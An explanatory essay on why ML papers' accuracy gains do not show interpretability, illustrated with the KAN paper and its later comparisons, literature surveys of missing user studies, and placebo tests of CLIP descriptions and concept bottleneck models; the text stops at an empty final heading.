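# When Better Accuracy Is Taken as Evidence of Interpretability in Machine Learning Papers

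## Why an accuracy result does not show that a model is understandable

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs, called models, by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. For instance, engineers who want a model to tell diseased lungs from healthy ones fit it to thousands of scans that doctors have labelled. They then measure its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer on scans left out of the fitting. The fitted rules can consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so some researchers try to build models that people can follow, or to explain models that people can't. Papers that introduce a new method often include a sentence such as "our method is more accurate and more interpretable".

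Saying that a method is more accurate and therefore more interpretable makes two claims that need different evidence. The method is more accurate if its outputs match the correct answers more often than earlier methods' outputs do. It is more interpretable if somebody can better understand how it reaches those outputs. A table of test scores can settle the claim about accuracy, but it doesn't support the claim about interpretability because it doesn't measure anyone's understanding of the method.

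### Performance, interpretability and explanation

Performance is how well a model does its task, measured against correct answers. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right; others include error and likelihood (the probability that the model gave to the correct answers). A researcher can compute any of these with only the model's outputs and the correct answers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) inferred from this that people who ask for interpretability on top of a good score must want something that the score leaves out. In one of Lipton's examples, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the hospital records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have withdrawn the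 treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have shown the same pattern.

Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs, so it depends on the person as well as the model. *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc and Germain, 2024) ties it to a given person and task. An explanation is anything offered to a person as an account of a model's output, such as a heatmap, a list of concepts or a written chain of reasoning. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a system's developers and end users are likely to want different things from an explanation.

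Lipton divided interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can directly understand how it works, and Lipton described three kinds of transparency. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. Experimenters usually measure this by how well a person can predict the model's output on a given input. Decomposability means only that someone can state what each part of the model means, such as a decision tree branch labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Fitting a linear model provably leads to a single solution, but Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

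Researchers produce post-hoc explanations for models that were not built to be readable. One popular kind is the saliency map, a heatmap marking the parts of an input said to matter most to the model's output. A common method computes, for each pixel of an image, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. Lipton warned that such a map is local and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

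A method can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with thousands of engineered inputs has algorithmic transparency, yet no one could work through it by hand. Lipton argued that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Calling a method "interpretable" does not specify which property it has. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list the word among the field's "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for terms that have several meanings.

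### Explanations that are wrong about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of an explanation that many papers conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar text to a model's decisions. Training makes the text sound like good reasons, but nothing guarantees that it matches the model's computation. They worry that a judge who reads such text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake it for the model's reasoning.

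Phillips and colleagues draw a similar distinction between decision accuracy (whether the answer is correct) and explanation accuracy (whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that answer). A system can give a correct answer with an unfaithful explanation, or the reverse. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, draw the same distinction based on where errors arise. What they call predictive accuracy falls when the model misrepresents the world, and descriptive accuracy falls when the explanation misrepresents the model. They also require that an explanation be relevant to its audience, since a patient and a statistician may need different things from the same model.

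Even a fully faithful explanation may leave people unable to predict the model's decisions. In the user study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only some of the participants who received entirely correct explanations became good at predicting an AI's decisions. Several of those who predicted well named the wrong feature when asked for the rule.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability by how they involve people.

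- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. An important comparison is with explanations that human experts produce.
- Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. In forward simulation they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation they also see the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.
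- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy metric, an automatic score used in place of a direct test of human understanding, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

User studies are experiments that measure what people can do, or what they believe, when given an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evaluation should match the claim, so a method that is claimed to help doctors should be tested with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. Researchers do not always follow this rule. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), four language models acting as raters judged between 34% and 51% of the interpretability claims they read to be stronger than the methods behind them could support.

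Doshi-Velez and Kim say that if earlier experiments with people have shown a class of models to be interpretable, a researcher can report better predictions within that class without recruiting new participants. The earlier experiments are then the evidence for interpretability, and the new accuracy result shows that models in that class now predict better.

An unfaithful explanation can also do well in a user study. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or the method. In a sanity check, they destroy what the explanation is meant to describe, for instance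 by randomising the model's weights, and check whether the explanation changes. In a placebo control, they make a method's human-readable content meaningless, for instance by replacing its concept names with random words, and check whether the accuracy gain remains.

Either test can contradict the inventors' claims about their method. This meets part of the demand in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that interpretability claims be falsifiable. But passing a test is not conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

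### An invented example

Suppose a hospital uses a scorecard to predict which patients will return within a month. The card lists three yes-or-no facts, gives points for each, and predicts a return if the total passes a threshold. Its designer labeled the facts only with their database codes, V3, V17 and V22. Nurses who have the card and a patient's chart try to predict the card's output, and they get 11 of 20 cases right, about as many as they would by guessing.

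An engineer refits the card's points on twice as many past patients, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The codes are the same, and the nurses still get 11 of 20 right. Another engineer keeps the original card's points but replaces its codes with words, so that V17 becomes "two or more admissions in the past year". The card's predictions don't change, so its accuracy stays at 80%, but the nurses now get 19 of 20 right.

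| Version of the card | Accuracy | Card outputs that nurses predict correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original points, codes | 80% | 11 of 20 |
| Refitted points, codes | 84% | 11 of 20 |
| Original points, plain words | 80% | 19 of 20 |

Suppose someone publishes the refitted card, with its codes, as "more accurate and more interpretable". The results table would show 84% against 80%, and it would show the same figures if they had made both changes. Since the figures don't depend on whether nurses understand the card any better, they are no evidence that nurses do.

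### The form of the error

Philosophers of science call a version of this mistake the problem of irrelevant conjunction. In *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, Fitelson (2002) notes that on naive deductive accounts of evidence, whatever supports a claim also supports the combination of that claim with any other, even an irrelevant one. Bayesian accounts, which count something as evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable, have a similar problem.

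*Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) gives a short derivation that applies directly here. Let A be "the method is more accurate", B "the method is more interpretable", and E the table of scores. The table supports A, so P(E | A) / P(E) is greater than 1. Adding B to A does not change the probability of the table, so P(E | A and B) = P(E | A). P(E | A and B) / P(E) is therefore also greater than 1, so the table supports the combined claim "more accurate and more interpretable". This does not show that the table supports B.

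Suppose that before seeing the table, a reader gives A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 40%, and thinks the two are independent. The whole sentence then has a probability of 20%. If the table raises the probability of A to 90%, the probability of the whole sentence rises to 36%, even though B is still at 40%.

Researchers make the inference in both directions. In one, they offer a model's high accuracy as proof that the reasons it displays are its real reasons. But very different mechanisms can reach the same accuracy, so the score can't show which one a model uses. Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*, tested a neural network and a much simpler classifier built on hand-designed image features. On 33 test images, each found 20 of the 21 cancers and raised 2 false alarms, for an accuracy of 90.9%.

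A high score can also rest on something irrelevant to the disease. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) compared models that classify images from inside the digestive tract. The most accurate model on their test images, at 95.5%, lost 9.4 percentage points when they covered an inset that the recording equipment had added to some pictures. Covering the inset made no significant difference to an older network, ResNet50. The accuracy scores alone would not have shown that the top model relied on the inset.

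Researchers also make the reverse inference, citing a readable explanation as evidence that a model is accurate for the right reasons. Monfared and colleagues found that heatmaps for their neural network highlighted the central prostate and pelvis in cancer cases. They took this as support for the view that the network had learned clinically relevant features rather than incidental features of the images. When they then tested the network on scans from another collection, its AUC was 0.494. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random cancer image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) They attributed the drop to differences in scanners, procedures and file formats, and they may be right, since a network that relies on the right organ can still fail on unfamiliar scans. But the heatmaps are still weak evidence. The paper displayed the cases where the network was most confident,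 and a prostate scan normally has the prostate near its centre, so a network that relied on the middle of every image could produce much the same maps.

### Why the inference is tempting

A model that relies on the right features should be more accurate, and it should also be easier to explain because its reasons are already familiar to people. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that diagnose lung cancer from scans. The models were more often right when the regions highlighted by LIME, a post-hoc explanation method, lay inside the lungs. In misclassified cases, the highlights fell mostly outside. Results like this make it seem safe to infer interpretability from accuracy, but this one assumes that LIME's highlights are faithful to the models, which is in question.

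Murdoch and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which accuracy and readability can improve together. If only a few factors drive an outcome, a model restricted to a few factors can predict better because the restriction is correct, and people can read it more easily because it is short. Accuracy is also necessary for learning about the data through a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) argues that an explanation cannot reveal the true relationships in the data if the model has failed to capture them. In its experiments, which used models built to span a range of accuracies on the same data, accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how well explanations matched those relationships. But a person can still understand an inaccurate model, as the nurses did with the plain-worded card.

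So an accuracy result can be some evidence of interpretability, and the probabilities show how much. If the table bears on B only by way of A, then

P(B | E) − P(B) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(A | E) − P(A)].

The last bracket is how much the table raised the probability of better accuracy (A). The bracket before it is how much more often methods of this kind are more interpretable (B) when they are more accurate than when they are not. Researchers dispute the size and even the sign of that difference, since many think that accuracy and interpretability trade off. Suppose the difference is 10 points, with 45% of the more accurate methods being more interpretable and 35% of the rest. Then the table that raised the probability of A from 50% to 90% raises the probability of B from 40% to 44%. A test with a few nurses and twenty charts would give much better evidence of interpretability.

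## Sorting a paper's claims and finding the evidence for each

A reader can begin appraising a paper by listing its claims and noting, for each one, what the authors measured and what they compared it with. If the paper reports neither a measurement nor a comparison for a claim, the authors have asserted that claim without testing it, however good their other results are.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). They wrote in the abstract that KANs outperform standard networks "in terms of accuracy and interpretability" on small scientific tasks. Other researchers have since compared the two designs many times, so we can see how each claim has held up.

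### How a KAN works

The standard network in these comparisons is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each connection multiplies its number by a fitted weight. Each node adds up what it receives and applies a fixed curve to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. In a KAN, every connection has a curve of its own, which training shapes, and the nodes only add. If the nodes in one layer have the values x₁ to xₙ, the value of node j in the next layer is

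yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ),

where each φ is a separate function of a single number. Liu and colleagues build these functions from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces.

The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. The one-variable functions can be too jagged for a network to learn, so Liu and colleagues allow more layers than the theorem does. They expect that most functions scientists care about can then be built from smooth one-variable functions.

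For instance, Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on examples of division, and it ended up with two logarithmic curves and one exponential, matching the identity x/y = exp(log x − log y) for positive x and y. Anyone who recognises the curves can write down the formula. To make a larger network readable in this way, they add a penalty that shrinks most of the curves during training, delete the nodes whose curves are weak, and replace each surviving curve with a named function such as a sine. Then they train the remaining constants again.

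### The evidence in the KAN paper

The list for this paper might look like this. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

| Claim | What Liu and colleagues measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| KANs fit known functions more accurately | Test error at each number of parameters | MLPs trained with the same optimiser |
| KANs solve a differential equation more accurately | Error against the known solution | A deeper and wider MLP |
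| KANs classify knots more accurately | 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters | DeepMind's MLP: 78.0% with about 300,000 |
| KANs are more interpretable | Worked examples, with no test on people | Nothing |

Experiments support the accuracy claim. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, KANs had lower error than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On the differential equation, a KAN was 100 times more accurate with a hundredth of the parameters. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison may be unfair to MLPs, because the true solution is a formula and KANs are good at formulas. They also report that KANs typically took ten times as long to train. On equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average.

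As evidence of interpretability, the KAN paper offers examples, several of which feature a hypothetical user called Alice. She looks at the plotted curves and decides what to do next, and one example assumes that she can guess the right functions "from staring at the KAN plot". The paper reports no test in which a real user tried this, or in which anyone tried to understand an MLP on the same problem.

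In the knot example, DeepMind's researchers had trained an MLP to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart, from 17 other properties. Using a saliency method, they identified three important properties, and mathematicians then found a formula and proved a new theorem. Liu and colleagues found the same three properties by looking at which curves in their KAN were strongest. This was probably more convenient, but it doesn't show that people understand KANs better than MLPs, since the MLP had already led mathematicians to the theorem.

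Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, accept that researchers who use explanations for scientific discovery may not need a broad test with people, because experts can check the discovered principle directly. By that standard, the knot example still supports the modest claim that specialists can use KANs to recover known relationships. Liu and colleagues say they had not yet discovered anything new about knots.

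Their results also show that a more accurate formula can be harder to read. KANs of three sizes gave formulas for the signature that were right for 62.6%, 71.9% and 84.0% of test knots. The most accurate one puts exponentials inside exponentials and has about twenty fitted constants. The mathematicians' formula, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), where the symbols stand for the three properties, has no fitted constants and is right for 83.1%, but it would rank below the longer formula in a table of accuracies.

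In an example from physics, Alice looks for the boundary between electron states that spread through a material and states that stay in one place. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The KAN gives her

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0,

which classifies 99.0% of cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that she could cross out small terms and round the coefficients to get close to the true answer. If she keeps the three largest terms and divides by 21.06, she has αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0. The form is right, but the constant is almost 30% too large, and she has to decide which terms to drop without knowing the answer.

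Smaller networks are not always easier to read. When Liu and colleagues built a KAN by hand for Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), they needed five layers. Automatic pruning produced a version with two, which converts each velocity into rapidity, a quantity that can simply be added. This may delight a physicist, but someone who has never heard of rapidity would find the five-layer version easier to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that squeezing information into a smaller space can make it harder to interpret.

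### Later comparisons of accuracy

Whether KANs are more accurate depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) count 11 parameters for each connection in a KAN layer with cubic splines on five intervals, and one in an MLP layer. A KAN therefore has many more parameters than an MLP with the same layers. Yu and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and compared them first at equal numbers of parameters, then at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

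MLPs did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs did better at fitting formulas, winning on seven of eight with equal numbers of parameters, and winning on two and losing on one with equal numbers of operations. Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test score during training, which inflates the scores of both designs but doesn't obviously explain the pattern across tasks.

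Yu and colleagues then looked for the source of the KAN's advantage on formulas. Unlike an MLP, a KAN has curves that are shaped by training and sit on the connections. When they gave an MLP trainable splines, it matched or beat the KAN on every formula. So the splines seem to explain the gain, which doesn't require the separate curves on every connection that Alice is supposed to read.

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe this as a common problem. Authors change several things at once, report a better score and credit the most interesting change, without removing the changes one by one to see which mattered. In one of their examples, from language modelling, other researchers tuned an old design, the LSTM, as carefully as its successors and found that it outperformed them. The inventors of the newer designs had credited architecture for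 gains that came largely from tuning. Liu and colleagues at least ask which of their two changes matters more, and include preliminary experiments on it in an appendix.

*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable to KANs. KANs were more accurate than MLPs on nine of 12 tabular datasets, and their accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher on average across all 12. But on nine of the 12, both designs had the same hidden layers, so the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. On a dataset of mushrooms, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the MLP took two. The experiment shows what to expect from swapping one design for the other with the layers unchanged, but it can't show whether an MLP of the KAN's size would have done as well.

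Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, did compare KANs with small MLPs. They predicted the air pressure over a wing section, using 98 simulations. A tuned MLP with about 725,000 parameters did slightly better than their best KAN, which was much smaller and needed fewer passes through the data. MLPs as small as the KAN or smaller matched it. Small MLPs also did well on the knot task. Liu and colleagues report in a caption that, soon after the KAN paper appeared, a laboratory at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy, so the 300,000 parameters in DeepMind's network were far more than the task needed.

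The accuracy claim is now limited to fitting formulas, and even there the advantage mostly disappears at equal compute. None of this counts against the interpretability claim, because KANs' curves would be just as easy to plot if KANs were less accurate at everything.

### Whether the same formula comes out twice

For a scientist to learn something about the world from a KAN's formula, training the network again should produce much the same formula. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that it often doesn't. The standard method picks the best-fitting named function for each curve separately. Over a short range, several functions may fit about equally well (part of a sine wave can look like part of a parabola), so a slight change in the curve can change the choice. A poor choice on one connection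 then distorts the numbers that reach the next.

They propose trying each candidate function inside the whole network instead. For each candidate, the program inserts the function, retrains the network briefly, records the error and restores the network. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest error. They tested this on ten physics equations with 25 candidate functions, changing the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds one at a time. On one equation, the median error fell from 9.49 to 0.02. Methods of this kind had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations.

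The standard method's results also varied widely when training was repeated from different random starting points. On another equation, its formulas had an average squared error of 1,310 over three starts, with a standard deviation of 2,210. The new method's average was 0.7. Sovrano and colleagues had switched off the standard method's optional preference for simple functions, so results may differ with it on. They also measured stability mainly by prediction error, which only indirectly measures whether the formulas from different starts agree.

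Given these results, a reader can also ask whether the accuracy figure belongs to the model that people are meant to read. The 81.6% on knots is the accuracy of a network with spline curves. Liu and colleagues also replaced the curves with named functions, which produces a different model, and one of the shorter formulas they obtained scored 77.8%. If authors report the network's score beside the formula, readers may credit the formula with an accuracy it doesn't have.

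### Interpretability by design and by citation

Later authors often repeat both of the KAN paper's claims. In *KAA*, Fang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put KANs inside graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked items, and reported improvements of more than 20% in some cases. Their abstract concerns performance and expressive power (the range of functions a network can represent), but in their review of earlier work they cite the KAN paper and credit KANs with "enhanced generalization ability and interpretability". Toledo and colleagues measured accuracy and how much computation was needed, and they also cite the KAN paper for "improved interpretability".

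Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a paper to cite somebody else's evidence where earlier experiments with people exist, but the KAN paper contains no such experiment. Its examples also involve much smaller networks than those in Toledo and colleagues' comparison. The KAN that learned division has three curves. The smallest network in the comparison has four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 nodes and three outputs, for a total of 368 curves (4×16 + 16×16 + 16×3). Even if people could read the small network easily, that would be little evidence that they could read the large one.

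Another way to skip the test is to call a model interpretable by design. Liu and colleagues describe KANs this way. Suh and colleagues found the same reasoning in papers without human evaluations, which argued that a method explainable by design doesn't need any. The argument is partly right, because a plotted KAN curve is a component of the model, so the plot can't misdescribe that component as a post-hoc explanation might. This gives a KAN something close to what Lipton calls decomposability, but it doesn't follow that a person can combine hundreds of curves to predict the output. Designers may also be poor judges of this. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were far too confident about their understanding of methods they had helped to make.

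Authors take this shortcut in two ways. Some declare a model interpretable by design, and others cite earlier work that calls it interpretable. The second way is easy to miss because, as Lipton and Steinhardt warn, authors may use the same word for different concepts. Liu and colleagues use "interpretable" for networks whose curves a scientist can turn into a formula. Toledo and colleagues mention interpretability when discussing healthcare decisions, where a reader would expect it to mean that a doctor can tell why the model flagged a patient. The citation connects the two uses, but nobody has shown that a model interpretable in one sense is interpretable in the other.

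### How often authors leave the test out

Several teams have searched the literature to see how common such gaps are. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers, for work on explainable or interpretable AI. They found 18,254 papers, and 253 of these had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had evaluated their method with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

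This figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any experiment mentioned only in the full text. The search phrases also left out "study", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study" counted only if it contained another phrase on the list. Suh and colleagues reply that even a rate ten times higher would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The 128 papers also vary in quality. Thirteen don't report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

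Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, searched fewer papers but had a language model read each one and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about it. The sample was 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

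To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. An error rate of 12% would be as large as the share of papers with user studies, although the model may make fewer mistakes on such a simple question. The 56% is also a count of claims, since nobody checked whether the faithfulness tests were sound. The sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Even so, 11% is a better estimate than 0.7% for mainstream machine learning research, though still low.

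They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is a test of plausibility. Four had run user studies, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how many papers would be undermined if an interpretability claim were false. The claim was that a language model's chain-of-thought, the steps it writes before its answer, faithfully describes its computation. The study used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the 1,000 most recent preprints on chain-of-thought up to June 2025 by how much they relied on this claim. Of these, 15.2% presented the steps as an explanation but did not rely on them. Another 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on the steps being faithful. This share was higher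 in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37), though these groups are small.

GPT-4o received only excerpts of up to 12,000 characters from each paper, chosen partly by searching for words such as "interpretability". The program counted papers with none of these words as making no claim, so it would have missed authors who rely on the written steps without using such words. On the other hand, a model given mostly the sentences about interpretability might overestimate how much the rest of the paper depends on them.

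Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, looked at the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They rated both the method and the claim on a three-level scale. The lowest level is association, such as finding that a pattern inside the model goes along with refusing a request. The next is intervention, such as finding that changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. The highest is a counterfactual about a single case, such as the claim that the model would have refused a particular request if the pattern had been different. They counted a possible overreach whenever the claim ranked higher than the method.

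By this measure, roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Language models rated the claims, and the main rater's average confidence fell from 4.9 for claims with no gap to 4.0 for gaps of two levels. But the raters' agreement about confidence was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this pattern may be specific to that model. The result also depends on how Joshi and colleagues interpret verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a strong causal claim, while some authors may use it loosely for a correlation. They therefore call the gaps potential ones, and attribute them to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

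## Testing whether the readable part caused the accuracy gain

A team can measure an accuracy gain correctly and still be wrong about its cause. Suppose they add a list of plain-English concepts to an image classifier, and accuracy rises by two points. The model may do better because it uses the concepts, but the same change may also have let the program average over more calculations or pass more information to its last stage. The gain therefore doesn't show that the concepts are the model's reasons, even though people can read them. Crediting the concepts without testing the other explanations is a special case of the problem of unexplained gains that Lipton and Steinhardt criticize.

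A placebo control tests for it. Just as a placebo pill matches the real one in everything except the active ingredient, the meaningless content should match the readable content in everything except meaning. If A₀ is the accuracy without the method, Aₚ the accuracy with the placebo and Aₘ the accuracy with the real content, then

Aₘ − A₀ = (Aₚ − A₀) + (Aₘ − Aₚ).

The first bracket is the part of the gain that doesn't depend on meaning, so only the second can count as evidence that the readable content matters. Researchers similarly use random baselines to test sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into candidate features.

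### Classifying images with written descriptions

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. It turns an image into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length, and the two lists are similar if the sentence fits the image. To classify a photo, a program compares it with "A photo of a waffle.", "A photo of a pancake." and so on, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar.

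Menon and Vondrick added descriptions written by the language model GPT-3, such as "a round shape" for waffles. Their method scores a photo in four steps:

1. Join the class name to each of its descriptions, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape."
2. Compute the similarity between the photo and each of these sentences.
3. Average the similarities for each class.
4. Pick the class with the highest average.

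For example, if the three waffle sentences have similarities of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.25, and the three pancake sentences have 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23, the method labels the photo a waffle because the waffle average is 0.28 and the pancake average is 0.26. Menon and Vondrick presented the method as more accurate and more explainable, since a user can look up which descriptions matched the photo best.

The program averages the same similarities it shows the user, so the display accurately reflects the calculation. But a high similarity for "a waffle, which has a round shape" may have nothing to do with roundness, because the sentence also contains the word "waffle". Some of GPT-3's descriptions are unlikely to have helped by matching the photo, such as "a sour and spicy smell", or "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish in that dataset.

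### Random words in place of the descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with text unrelated to the class, using random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". They tested three versions of CLIP, each with a different network for processing images (the backbone), and averaged accuracy over eight datasets.

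| Backbone | GPT-3 descriptions | Random words and characters |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 58.56% | 58.57% |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.14% | 68.95% |
| ResNet50 | 54.77% | 54.20% |

With ViT-B/32, CLIP alone scored 57.34%. Adding the descriptions raised this by 1.22 points, and adding the random text raised it by 1.23. The descriptions did slightly better than the random text on the other two backbones. But on ResNet50, random words without the random characters reached 55.24%, higher than the descriptions.

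The random texts weren't perfectly matched to GPT-3's descriptions, because Roth and colleagues used 30 random texts for each class regardless of how many descriptions GPT-3 had written. In a closer test, they drew one random set of GPT-3's descriptions, as large as the average list, and gave it to every class. Because the classes share the same descriptions, the descriptions can't help tell a waffle from a pancake. Accuracy was 58.16%, which keeps about two thirds of the gain, though the standard deviation of 1.01 points is nearly as large as the gain itself.

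Roth and colleagues think that the averaging does most of the work. Each added phrase shifts the sentence's list of numbers a little, and the average over many phrases is a steadier estimate of what the class name means to CLIP. To test this, they scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. If CLIP were recognising distinctive features, the best match should have been informative. (This test is a little unfair to the descriptions, since a class with a longer list has more chances of a high match.)

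### Where the meaning does matter

CLIP does respond to what the descriptions mean. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, accuracy fell to 55.03%, well below plain CLIP. The swapped lists can't serve as a placebo control because they are misleading rather than inert. The result shows that wrong descriptions reduce accuracy, but correct ones could still improve it only slightly.

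They also shuffled the words within each class's list, which gave an accuracy of 57.55%. They count this as approaching the full method, but it is only 0.21 points above plain CLIP, so shuffling removed most of the gain. Adding the descriptions to random text with a category word in every sentence raised accuracy slightly, from 59.47% to 60.21%.

Random words produce about the same accuracy gain as the descriptions, so the gain is not evidence that CLIP recognised round shapes and grid patterns. The gain is still real, and the descriptions may still affect some predictions.

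A placebo control can also give evidence that the readable part matters. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 for one category word per dataset, to use in sentences like "A photo of a food: a waffle." This raised plain CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%. They then swapped the category words between datasets. On food photos, accuracy was 84.66% with "food", 79.41% with "breed" and 82.59% with no category word, so the word's meaning mattered there. On satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but "food", which makes no sense for a satellite image, raised it to 47.81%, about seven of the same eight points.

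### Concept bottleneck models

Descriptions are part of CLIP's input, so a researcher can replace them with different ones. In a concept bottleneck model, the readable words are only names for the model's internal numbers. Changing those names would not change the accuracy, so a placebo has to change the information in the numbers.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models under that name in 2020. The first stage looks at an input, such as a photo of a bird, and predicts a list of named concepts, such as "red plumage" and "pointed beak". The second stage predicts the species from the concepts alone. A user can read the concepts and can also intervene by correcting a wrong one and letting the second stage predict again. The first stage passes on only a yes or no for each concept in a hard model, and a probability, such as 0.73, in a soft model.

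Leakage occurs when these numbers carry information that doesn't belong to the concept. For instance, a model might give "red plumage" a probability of 0.91 for one red species and 0.97 for another. A reader would take both to mean yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

Mutual information makes this precise. I(C; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the model's number for it and Y the label. The concept leaks information about the label if

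I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain why ordinary training allows this. It rewards the model if the concept can be recovered from Ĉ, but does not penalize anything else that Ĉ contains. In the worst case, Ĉ could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective. They propose penalizing whatever Ĉ reveals about the image beyond the concept.

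### High accuracy from an irrelevant concept

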